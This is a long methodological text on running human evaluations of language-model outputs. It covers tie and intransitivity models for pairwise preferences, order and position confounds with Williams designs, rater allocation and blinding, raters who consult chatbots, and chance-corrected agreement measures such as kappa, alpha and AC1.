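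Davidson's model adds one number, *v*, for how readily raters declare a tie. The chances that A wins, B wins or the rater declares a tie are in the proportions *a* : *b* : *v*√(*ab*). If *v* is 0, ties never happen and the formula becomes Bradley and Terry's. Otherwise, ties are most common between conditions of equal strength.

The method of handling ties can change the result considerably. Suppose 60 raters compare prompts A and B, and 25 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If each tie counts as half a win for each prompt, A has 40 wins and B has 20, so A is twice as strong as B. Davidson's model estimates the ratio from the clear preferences alone, 25 to 5, which makes A five times as strong. In a forced choice, the 30 undecided raters would have to guess. If they split evenly, the result would again be 40 to 20, and nobody could tell that half the raters had no preference.

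The raters who notice no difference may be the most important part of the result when checking an automated finding. If the finding is that prompt B makes summaries noticeably worse, 30 raters who notice nothing are evidence against it. Forcing raters to choose one text still has an advantage when differences are subtle, because people who feel they are guessing may be right slightly more often than chance.

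Raters can also have different reasons for not choosing. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that classical models treat a tie as a sign that two competitors are nearly equal. In its analysis of which features decide a comparison, however, the lack of a winner on a feature may only mean that the feature did not stand out. Similarly, a rater who marks "no preference" may find both summaries equally good or equally bad, or may not care about the quality in question. Separate options for "both good" and "both bad" would distinguish some of these cases.

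### Preferences that go round in circles

The Bradley–Terry model gives each condition a single strength, so it assumes that preferences form a consistent order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity and give rock–paper–scissors as a case where it fails.

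Majority preferences between pairs can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose 60 raters belong to three groups of 20, and each group ranks three prompts from best to worst. One group values accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another values brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third values detail and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 40 to 20.

Every prompt has 60 wins, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for each pair. But in each pair, two-thirds of the raters prefer the same prompt. A reader who saw only the strengths would conclude that the prompt made no difference.

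*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that forcing circular preferences onto one scale can produce unstable or distorted rankings. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for circular preferences, including *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). With only three conditions, it is easier to publish the three win rates next to the strengths. The problem grows with the number of conditions, since with ten conditions the model has to reproduce 45 win rates from ten strengths.

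### Similarity ratings in the PerSEval survey

Similarity ratings are already numbers, so they don't need a model of this kind. Dasgupta and colleagues had used such ratings to test PerSEval before the survey with 339 respondents. PerSEval multiplies responsiveness (1 minus EGISES) by a penalty for inaccuracy.

Their survey had 169 respondents, all graduate students aged 25 to 40, from computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. Each respondent saw six pairs of summaries of one news article and rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 6. Two readers had written one pair themselves, and five of the study's ten summarisers had each produced one of the other pairs. Respondents didn't know which was which. Two people rated each set of six pairs, in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Covering all ten summarisers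 for one pair of readers therefore took four people, so 169 respondents would be enough for about 42 pairs of readers.

As in the later survey, the researchers calculated responsiveness from the ratings. But nobody had rated accuracy, so the penalty in the "human" score came from automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases. The paper gives results for seven versions of the human score, each using a different automatic measure. The correlations between these versions and the best form of PerSEval ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. The abstract gives 0.73 and the conclusion 0.79.

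These figures are probably too favourable. Dasgupta and colleagues tried 11 values for one setting of the penalty, chose the value that best matched the human scores, and reported the match on the same data. Each correlation was also calculated from only ten summarisers.

In the survey paper, Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether separate scores could replace similarity ratings. Two datasets from OpenAI, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts, contain people's scores from 1 to 7 for individual summaries. The researchers treated the difference between two people's scores as the distance between the summaries meant for them. With this substitute, one form of PerSEval had a correlation with the human version of 0.90 on the news articles but −0.89 on the Reddit posts, although the two datasets have the same structure. They concluded that differences between ratings cannot replace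 direct judgements of similarity.

The rank correlations of 0.80 and −0.80 are weak evidence for that conclusion on their own, because each dataset supplied only four models. Ranking four models at random would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. The datasets also contained no summaries written for particular readers, so the researchers had to build substitutes by joining existing summaries.

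Researchers can't calculate how much a model adapts to its readers from separate scores alone, because the scores measure how good each text is, and texts can be equally good in different ways. A headline about a bridge detour and a headline about the cost of the repairs might both deserve a 6 out of 7, so their difference would be 0, as if they were the same headline. Two headlines that are identical except for one digit might get a 6 and a 2, if the digit makes one of them false.

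### Can outsiders judge personalisation?

No respondent in either survey was the reader a model had written for. Dasgupta and colleagues considered a direct test of personalisation impractical, because raters would have to work as a team to compare the model's summaries with the ones they had wanted themselves, so they used similarity ratings instead. An outsider can compare two headlines without knowing what Ana likes, and her own headline already contains some evidence of what she wanted.

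One objection is that similarity depends on what a reader cares about. An outsider may rate the two bridge headlines from the start of this section as very similar because both report the closure, the date and the repairs. For Ana, the mention of a detour may be the only difference that matters. Outsiders' ratings will then understate how different the headlines are to her.

The more serious objection is that similarity ratings would not change if the model swapped Ana's headline with Ben's. Outsiders could detect the swap if the researchers asked them which headline is closer to the one Ana wrote. That question doesn't require them to adopt her preferences either, but it still has the limits of using a single reference.

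Similarity ratings by outsiders can therefore help validate the distances used in a score like EGISES, and so support a claim that a model responds to differences between readers. Showing that the model serves readers better requires other evidence.

*Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers*, which shares two authors with the PerSEval paper, draws the stronger conclusion that PerSEval scores need no further human check in its setting. The paper tests whether more varied reading histories make better training data for summarisers. It reports an average improvement of 61.2 per cent on PSE-SU4, a form of PerSEval, and no new human evaluation. It argues that outsiders can't judge personalisation directly because they can't adopt a user's changing preferences from a long and noisy reading history. It also cites the strong correlations between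 PerSEval and human judgement found in the 2024 survey.

The premise about outsiders is reasonable, but it leaves out the users, who could supply their own reading histories and judge headlines written for them. That would be slower and more expensive than surveying students, but raters wouldn't have to imagine another person's preferences.

The premise about strong correlations is weaker. For PSE-SU4, the paper cites a correlation of 0.6 and two kinds of rank correlation, 0.6 and 0.51. These figures match only one of the seven human versions in the 2024 results. In the other six, the first kind of rank correlation ranges from −0.33 to 0.56 and is negative in four.

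One of those six versions has an ordinary correlation of 0.96 but a rank correlation of 0.05. This is probably because one summariser, BigBird-Pegasus, scored 0.143 on PSE-SU4 while the other nine scored between 0.004 and 0.032. One extreme value can produce a high ordinary correlation even if the two scores rank the rest quite differently. The 2025 paper also describes strong correlations for two separate stages, responsiveness and the accuracy penalty, but the 2024 tables give human correlations only for the combined score.

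A new effect still needs to be checked even when the score is well validated. The largest improvement on PSE-SU4 was about 75 per cent, for a summariser that had scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the 2024 study. If it started from a similar score in the later study, it gained about 0.003. The 2024 respondents never saw summaries from before and after the new training, so their ratings can't show whether a reader would notice the change.

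## Who rates, which pairs they see and in what order

Suppose the researcher with the 40 articles asks 100 raters which of two summaries is better, and always shows prompt A's summary on the left. Ten raters pick the left-hand text without reading either one, and the other 90 split evenly. Prompt A wins by 55 to 45, although the people who read the summaries had no overall preference. The side of the screen is a confound because it varies with the prompt and can produce a difference between the prompts by itself.

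Other confounds come from the questionnaire and the raters. Raters may answer differently at the start and at the end because they get used to the task or tired of it. One text can change how they see the next, which researchers call carry-over. If different people rate the two conditions, one group may be more generous. Researchers can deal with most of these problems by deciding who rates what, and in which order, but they must do so before they collect any answers.

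### How much position and order matter

Position sometimes has little effect on people's choices. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and LLM judgements of answers in several languages, repeated 10 per cent of its pairs with the two answers swapped. On average, the human verdict stayed the same in over 90 per cent of cases, so position can have decided at most one verdict in ten. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the images most similar to a reference image, and were slightly more likely to choose those closer to it on the page. The images had been placed at random, so this mostly added noise instead of favouring particular images.

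Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters favoured reply A, but they also favoured it when they judged each reply separately, so its position in the pair may not be the reason.

Results for LLM judges vary more. The LLM judge in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the human raters. But in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared news summaries in both orders and reversed its decision about half the time. Excluding ties, it chose the second summary 74 per cent of the time. Position probably matters more when two texts are close in quality, which is when researchers most need a human check.

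The order of the questions can also affect ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier research in which people labelled texts as hate speech or offensive language. The share of texts given each label depended on which label the form asked about first, and splitting the task over two screens also changed the results. In a study of summaries, a rater who has just marked one summary as more accurate may feel obliged to call it better overall. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* reports that judgements also change with the order of the texts.

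Some evidence on fatigue comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which followed three people who labelled texts in successive batches. Someone who stops thinking about each text tends to repeat the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh. Runs of five or more were most common in the batches where agreement among the three people fell most steeply. But the increase in average run length was clear for only two of them, and runs would also get longer if the later batches happened to contain more texts of one kind.

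Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three sets of ratings by crowd workers and found clear evidence that one text can affect the next one's score in two ways. A poor text can make the next one look better by contrast, or it can drag the next score down. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed the contrast effect while working. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this annotator tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have got after more objective texts.

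Raters' standards can also drift over months. Many of the models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) stay fixed while visitors judge them over a long period, so a change in the votes on those models cannot come from the models themselves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used these votes to study the voters and concluded that their standards had risen. A researcher who collects ratings of prompt A in spring and prompt B in autumn could mistake a change in standards for an effect of the prompt.

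### From swapping sides to a Williams design

Counterbalancing varies order and pairing across raters so that neither coincides with the conditions being compared. With two summaries, the researcher shows prompt A's on the left to half the raters and on the right to the other half. The ten raters who always pick the left now give five votes to each prompt, so the result is 50 to 50 if the other 90 split evenly. Swapping sides does not recover the ten raters' opinions, however. If the 90 attentive raters preferred A by 54 to 36, the total would be 59 to 41, instead of the 60 to 40 expected if all 100 had preferred A at that rate.

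Longer sequences need a more careful plan. Suppose each rater scores one summary from each of four prompts, A to D. A Latin square lists four sequences, arranged so that each prompt appears once in each position. The table shows a simple Latin square and an improved version that the statistician E. J. Williams published in 1949.

| Sequence | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
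| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Both squares spread the effect of tiredness evenly, because each prompt comes last once. But in the simple square, B comes directly after A in three of the four sequences and never directly after C or D. If prompt A produces terrible summaries, B's will look good by contrast. In the Williams design, every prompt directly follows every other prompt once.

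To build one, the researcher numbers the conditions and starts the first sequence with 1, then alternates between the lowest and highest remaining numbers. For four conditions, this gives 1, 2, 4, 3. Each further sequence adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with the highest number going back to 1. This works for an even number of conditions. With an odd number, some conditions directly follow each other twice and others never do, so the method also requires every sequence in reverse.

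The survey by Patel and colleagues had nine model pairs, meaning the pairs of headlines that three models wrote under three prompts. If we number them in the order of the form, the first sequence and its reverse are:

- 1, 2, 9, 3, 8, 4, 7, 5, 6
- 6, 5, 7, 4, 8, 3, 9, 2, 1

Shifting each of these through all nine numbers gives 18 sequences. Across them, each model pair appears twice in every position and directly follows each of the others twice. With 339 respondents, 15 of the sequences would each be seen by 19 people and the other three by 18. Each model pair would come first for about 38 people.

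In that plan, everybody would still rate the users' own headlines first. If those headlines joined the rotation, there would be ten pairs, and because ten is even, ten sequences would be enough, with about 34 people assigned to each. That seems better for this survey, because the rating of the users' own headlines affects all nine comparisons and respondents gave it before they had any practice with the scale.

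A computer can instead shuffle the order of the pairs separately for each rater. With 339 raters, each of the nine model pairs would usually come first between 26 and 49 times, which is probably balanced enough. With only 18 raters, an average of about one pair would never come first.

A Williams design balances only the influence of the immediately preceding text. When all the headlines concern one article, a rater's memory of the second pair may still affect how they judge the eighth. Raters who quit partway also upset the balance, especially if they quit because of one condition's texts.

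### What the survey's fixed sequence left open

The survey showed the headlines in a fixed order. For each model, headlines from C-0-shot, the prompt with two reading histories, came two places before those from the richest prompt. Even a small drift in the ratings over those two places could look like an effect of the prompt.

Suppose headlines seem more alike as people keep reading about the same event, and ratings rise by 0.05 points per pair on the six-point scale. The richest prompt's headlines then get ratings 0.1 points higher than those from C-0-shot, which reduces their measured distance from each other by 0.02. If the users' own headlines are 0.6 apart and the model's are really 0.4 apart under both prompts, the ratio of the model's distance to the users' falls from 0.67 to 0.63. Without the weights, the score worsens by about 0.03. The automatic score worsened by only 0.010 to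 0.016 for the three models in the survey.

We do not know whether the ratings drifted. We cannot tell from the improvement in the human score for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, because the same drift can raise one model's score and lower another's. If Mistral's headlines were further apart than the users' own, a smaller rated distance would be closer to the users' distance and improve the score.

The fixed order also kept each model in one part of the form. Llama 2 13B Chat always came near the start and Tulu V2 DPO 7B at the end, so fatigue would have affected Tulu's results most.

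Patel and colleagues rotated the three pairs of users for each article, apparently giving each pair to a different respondent. Each user is in two of the three pairs, so one user's unusual taste cannot dominate the results for an article. But the prompts were in the same order for all three pairs, and differences between pairs can't be separated from differences between respondents. If the ratings for Ana and Ben are lower than those for Ana and Chloe, Ana and Ben's headlines may differ more, or the respondent who rated them may have been stricter.

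A fixed order also makes a more recent study harder to interpret. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, told some people that the language model they were about to use was stronger or weaker than it was. All 162 participants first made an image, then wrote a message to an employer, then invented funny acronyms. The description's effect on how people worked with the model was clearest in the acronym task. That may be because this task depends most on the user's own ideas, as the paper suggests, or because it came last.

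### One condition per rater, or all of them?

Showing each rater only one condition prevents carry-over between conditions, but differences in raters' generosity can then distort the comparison. Suppose prompt A's summary deserves a 4 out of 5 and prompt B's deserves a 3. A strict rater sees only A and gives it a 4. A lenient rater, who adds a point to everything, sees only B and also gives it a 4, so the summaries appear equally good. If both raters score both summaries, the strict rater gives A a 4 and B a 3, and the lenient rater gives them a 5 and a 4, so the one-point difference appears in both sets of scores.

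If the researcher randomly assigns enough people to each group, strict and lenient raters will roughly even out across groups. This takes more people, but is sometimes the only option. Morabito and colleagues showed each participant only one description because they couldn't credibly tell the same person that a model was both advanced and outdated. Covering every combination of model and description took 18 groups of nine people.

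Asking everyone to rate everything can take a lot of their time. In *CWF*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate popular-science articles from six systems, with the order of the systems counterbalanced. Each questionnaire had 40 rating questions and took a median of almost 14 minutes, so all six would take a typical participant well over an hour.

For the 40 news articles, the researcher could use a compromise:

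| | Articles 1–20 | Articles 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the raters | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| The other half | Prompt B | Prompt A |

Each rater sees summaries from both prompts, and each article is summarized under both, so a lenient rater raises both prompts' scores and a difficult article lowers both. No rater reads two summaries of the same article, so nobody already knows the story from an earlier summary. This plan only works for questions about single summaries, because a rater choosing between two needs to see both.

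### Why some items need two raters

Suppose one rater gives summary 1 a 4, and a different rater gives summary 2 a 1. The difference of three points could come from the summaries, from the raters or from both. It becomes possible to separate them if each person also rates the other summary:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 2 |
| Second rater | 3 | 1 |

Both raters score Summary 2 two points lower than Summary 1, and the second rater is one point stricter with both summaries. Real ratings are less consistent. When two people disagree about a text, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have made a mistake. To find out which, the researcher has to have some people rate the same text twice.

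Not every item needs a second rater. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) tested ways to allocate a fixed number of judgements when comparing summarisation systems. Collecting one judgement per summary across more articles worked better than collecting several per summary. A second judgement improves the estimate for that summary, but judging a summary of another article adds more evidence about the system.

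A small overlap is therefore a reasonable compromise. If 50 of the 339 respondents had rated a combination of article and users that another respondent had already rated, the survey would have covered about 96 articles instead of 113, but Patel and colleagues could have estimated how much the ratings depended on the respondent.

The total number of raters also matters. A study with three judgements for each of 100 summaries may have used three people who read everything or 300 who read one summary each. Steen and Markert simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, in which all systems were equally good. With three raters in total, common statistical tests reported a difference about 40 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. These tests count one rater's preference for a system as new evidence each time it recurs. With 60 raters, the rate was about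 8 per cent.

Readers often cannot tell how a study assigned its raters. Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summaries, published from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 described the assignment in full.

### Volunteers, crowd workers, experts and intended readers

The respondents to the 2024 survey were student volunteers. Volunteers cost little and have no financial reason to rush, but the researcher has to take whoever is willing. Crowd workers do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so a researcher can recruit hundreds of them quickly. Experts are slower and more expensive, and people often assume that experts agree with each other more.

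Liu and colleagues found otherwise in 2023, when they trained a small summarisation model, BART, to imitate larger ones and tested how close it came to GPT-3.5. Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed qualification tests compared each pair of news summaries, with two minutes per task. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.064, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers were worried about the quality of these answers, so they carefully judged summaries of 50 articles themselves, and their own agreement was 0.044.

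So the low figure for the crowd was not good evidence of careless work. The experts tended to agree when GPT-3.5's summary was clearly better and to disagree when both summaries were good. Both groups also reached the same overall result. The table lists wins for GPT-3.5 first and then for BART, and counts a tie as a win for each.

| Version of BART | Crowd, 100 articles | Experts, 50 articles |
|---|---|---|
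| Trained on the original reference summaries | 87 to 20 | 49 to 2 |
| Trained on GPT-4's summaries | 62 to 41 | 35 to 18 |

The crowd's margins were narrower, particularly in the first comparison, where BART won or tied 20 per cent of the time with the crowd and 4 per cent with the experts. Careless or random answers would narrow the margins, since they pull a result towards an even split. However, the experts were the paper's co-authors, who knew the task well but were not independent.

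Sometimes the best raters are the people the text is for. Fu and colleagues recruited 30 children with an average age of 10, 30 teenagers and 30 adults, and each person rated articles written for their own group, so adults didn't have to guess what children find confusing. The readers' ratings sometimes differed from the LLM judge's. For adult articles, the judge scored a model with 14 billion parameters lower than one with 3 billion (3.19 against 3.44 out of 5), while the adults rated the larger model higher (3.90 against 3.78).

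### Blinding and attention checks

In a blind study, raters do not know which condition produced a text. Morabito and colleagues measured how people's ratings can change when they think they do know. Before using the model, participants who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those whose description undersold it. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The description had no effect on the quality of what participants produced with the model, as graded by GPT-5. If raters know that prompt B is supposed to be the improved version, some of its advantage in the ratings may come from that knowledge.

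Removing the labels may not be enough. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, warns that style, length and response speed can all influence votes. The researcher with the 40 articles can remove the difference in speed by showing both summaries at the same time. But if prompt B's summaries are always longer, an attentive rater may soon recognise them whichever side of the screen they are on.

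Researchers also need to spot raters who are not reading. They can include a question with an obvious answer, such as a pair in which one summary belongs to a different article, or look for impossibly fast answers and people who give the same score throughout. Fu and colleagues used several such checks and kept 90 of their 98 recruits. Without the exclusions for speed and inconsistency, no system's score would have changed by more than 0.041 points, and the top three would have stayed in the same order.

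Morabito and colleagues tried to catch software by adding a button that people could not see but an automated browser could find. They removed and replaced ten participants. Both teams decided whom to exclude without looking at which condition each participant was in. A researcher who knows the conditions may be quicker to find fault with participants whose answers go against the result the researcher hopes for.

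### Raters who ask a chatbot

If a rater pastes two summaries into a chatbot and copies its choice, the researcher unknowingly gets a language model's judgment instead of a human's. This is especially harmful when the original scorer was also a language model, because the two models may share a bias.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often participants in online studies get help from ChatGPT. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records and looked for relevant conversations that overlapped with a study. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1 per cent involved help from ChatGPT, and the rate did not rise over time. About two-thirds of the participants had used it for a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64 per cent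 of the assisted submissions.

Other published estimates range up to 35 per cent. They rely on self-reports or error-prone detection software, and usually cover one type of task. Some of those tasks, such as summarising scientific texts, are well suited to AI. Both figures can be right if people rarely use AI overall but often use it for long writing tasks. The 1 per cent estimate is the most direct evidence, but it is uncertain. It may be too low, because about three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, where the researchers could not see their conversations. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week.

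Researchers also disagree about how much AI help distorts results. Westwood and Frederick, who argued in 2026 that AI contamination of surveys is substantial, projected that AI help with 4.4 per cent of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Another simulation found that help with 10 per cent of responses would shrink an effect slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In a survey of 339 people, 1 per cent is three or four respondents, which should rarely matter. A panel of three raters is much more vulnerable, because one rater who relies heavily on AI could supply a third of the judgements.

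Common safeguards would miss many of these cases. Prolific's detection tool covers only open-ended questions, but more than half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Admitting only workers with a high approval rate, as Morabito and colleagues did, also helps little, since researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions. Nguyen and colleagues had their raters justify each choice in writing, which gives a detector text to examine but also gives tired raters another reason to use a chatbot.

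### Texts that raters cannot check

Even honest, attentive raters cannot judge a text properly if they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Patel and colleagues thought it impractical to have respondents compare headlines with whole articles. Each respondent would have needed to compare 20 headlines with one article, and it isn't obvious what a similarity rating between a ten-word headline and a whole article would mean. Reading time was probably not the main obstacle, since the article was usually short.

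With longer texts, raters may skip the parts that matter. *compar:IA* warns that some visitors to its site may not read both answers carefully, and that the beginning of an answer can influence preferences too much. It lists these as known risks but does not measure them there. If they apply, raters could easily miss an error that prompt B introduces near the end of its summaries.

Factual errors are easy to miss in short texts too. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts rechecked 160 of the website's comparisons, looking up claims with tools such as search engines. They agreed with the website's visitors in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, and with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often. *Chatbot Arena* attributes this gap mostly to visitors' mistakes and to factual errors that visitors overlooked.

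The 2026 study by Fu and colleagues gives a more recent example, with articles on artificial intelligence, biology and medicine. Adding a fact-checking step to one of its systems raised an automatic accuracy score from 3.72 to 4.05 out of 5 for children's articles, and by equal amounts for teenagers' and adults' articles. This score uses much the same method as the fact-checking step, so it may be too favourable. But when measured by a separate automatic method, the share of supported claims also rose, from 58 to 72 per cent. Readers in all three groups nevertheless rated the fact-checked articles slightly lower.

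The readers may have been right, since they were mostly asked whether an article was clear, relevant and interesting, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the corrections made the text denser and more formal. They were also asked whether the science seemed reliable, but a ten-year-old has no good way to verify a claim about a cancer drug. For an article like that, a researcher needs one panel of people who know the medicine to check the claims against sources, and another of children to say whether they can follow the explanation.

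## Measuring agreement among raters

When several people rate the same texts, the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is how often they give the same answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters, who could choose reply A, reply B or neither, agreed 59 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement was probably luck. They chose A 43 per cent of the time, B 37 per cent and "neither" 20 per cent, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 36 per cent of the time.

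Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. Most of the coefficients that researchers use have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters, that gives (0.59 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.36. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A result below 0 means raters disagree more than chance predicts, as *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) explains. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so every estimate of chance agreement depends on an assumption.

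### What each measure assumes

| Measure | Suitable data | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | None: every match counts |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters throughout, unordered categories | Each rater answers at random but keeps their own proportion of each answer |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of ratings for every item, possibly from different people, unordered categories | All raters answer at random in the same proportions |
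| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps; categories, ranks or numbers | Someone shuffles all the ratings among the items |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered categories | Raters guess on some items only, and then pick every category equally often |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | No guessing; rater differences and slips are random variation around an item's true score |

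Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 20 summaries:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 10 | 4 |
| First rater rejects | 1 | 5 |

They agree on 15 of the 20, so percent agreement is 0.75.

To calculate Cohen's kappa, the researcher needs each rater's acceptance rate. The first rater accepts 14 summaries (0.70) and the second accepts 11 (0.55). If they answered independently at those rates, both would accept a summary with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, and both would reject it with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.48.

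Fleiss' kappa pools the raters' answers to estimate chance agreement. Of the 40 answers, 25 (0.625) are acceptances, so chance agreement is 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.53. The resulting kappa is 0.47. With more than two raters, observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three raters accept a summary and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so that summary contributes one-third.

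Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 40 answers, drawn at random without replacement, differ. That chance is 2 × (25 ÷ 40) × (15 ÷ 39) = 0.48, so alpha is 1 − (0.25 ÷ 0.48), which is again 0.48. For numerical ratings, alpha usually uses squared differences, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. The raters don't have to be human, and some researchers treat each language model or prompt template as a rater.

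Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. His model assumes that raters who guess between two categories match half the time, and that guessing is more common when the answers split more evenly. If *p* is the overall share of acceptances, chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.47, which makes AC1 0.53. To find chance agreement with more categories, the researcher multiplies each category's share by 1 minus that share, adds up the results, and divides by the number of categories minus one. A related coefficient, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

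The four chance-corrected coefficients for this table all fall between 0.47 and 0.53, so the choice among them hardly matters. The small sample matters much more, because it gives this kappa a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.87.

### When almost every answer is yes

Suppose two raters judge 100 summaries. They both accept 90 of them and disagree on the other 10, with each rater rejecting five that the other accepts.

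Each rater accepts 95 per cent of the summaries, so Cohen's formula gives a chance agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This is slightly higher than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is negative. Gwet's formula gives a chance agreement of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The table compares these raters with another pair who also agree on 90 of 100 summaries, but who both accept 45 and both reject 45.

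| Measure | Both accept 90, both reject 0 | Both accept 45, both reject 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Percent agreement measures how often the raters gave the same answer. Kappa and alpha show whether the raters agree about which summaries are worse than the rest. In the lopsided case, the raters don't agree on this at all, because each accepted every summary the other rejected. AC1 estimates how much the raters agree beyond lucky guesses, if they guess the way Gwet assumes.

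Real studies produce similar results. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), people labelled whether a model's messages showed various human-like behaviours. For one behaviour, raters agreed 95.57 per cent of the time but alpha was only 0.101, which the researchers attributed to the imbalance between the labels. Those two figures imply that the rarer label made up only about 2.5 per cent of the answers. In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), people deciding whether a term was a euphemism agreed only 71.74 per cent of the time, but alpha was higher, at 0.415, so their labels must have been split far more evenly.

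### The dispute over AC1

The main argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall without the raters getting any worse. Suppose two raters independently judge 95 per cent of summaries correctly, whether the summary is good or bad. They will agree about 90.5 per cent of the time on any collection of summaries. If half the summaries are good, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. If 95 per cent are good, kappa falls to 0.45 and AC1 rises to 0.89. A researcher studying a good model would therefore get a low kappa and might wrongly blame the raters.

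The main argument against AC1 is that it can be high for raters who haven't read anything. Suppose two people each accept a random 95 per cent of the summaries without reading them. They will agree on about 90.5 per cent of the summaries, and their AC1 will be about 0.90. Their kappa will be about 0, which better reflects that they agree only by chance.

These two arguments are hard to settle because both pairs of raters can produce the same table. If all 100 summaries are good, careful raters who each wrongly reject 5 per cent of them give the same pattern of answers as the people clicking at random, so no formula applied to that table can distinguish the two pairs. The researcher would have to add some bad summaries and see whether the raters reject them.

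AC1 also depends on how many categories the researcher counts. In the evenly split case, it is 0.80 with two categories. If the form had offered three more options that nobody chose, and the researcher counted those too, AC1 would rise to 0.89, while kappa would stay at 0.80.

The best measure depends on the claim. If a researcher is only reporting that both raters accepted most summaries, percent agreement or AC1 is reasonable, and kappa would make agreement look needlessly poor. But if the claim is that prompt B produces more bad summaries than prompt A, the rejections matter most, and an AC1 of 0.89 would hide that the raters never agreed on a rejection. Publishing the full table of answers avoids most of this problem. Reporting two coefficients also helps, as *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) does with alpha and AC2.

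### Ratings close to the top of the scale

Skew also affects agreement statistics on scales with more than two points. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use records of someone's app activity to personalise their answers. The records are synthetic, so two people checked a sample for quality. They rated 30 activity histories on seven qualities and 100 user questions on two, each from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 4.23 to 5.00. Zhang and colleagues chose AC1 over Cohen's kappa because such concentrated ratings can distort kappa, and they reported AC1 values from 0.670 to 1.000.

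They published no kappa values, but their other figures show how much kappa would differ from AC1. On two of the seven qualities, both raters gave every history a 5. AC1 is then 1, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. For how realistic the questions were, exact agreement was 97.9 per cent and AC1 was 0.979. The averages suggest that each rater gave a 4 to one question, but not the same one, so kappa would be about −0.01. For how human the questions sounded, AC1 was 0.670, and kappa would be roughly 0.25.

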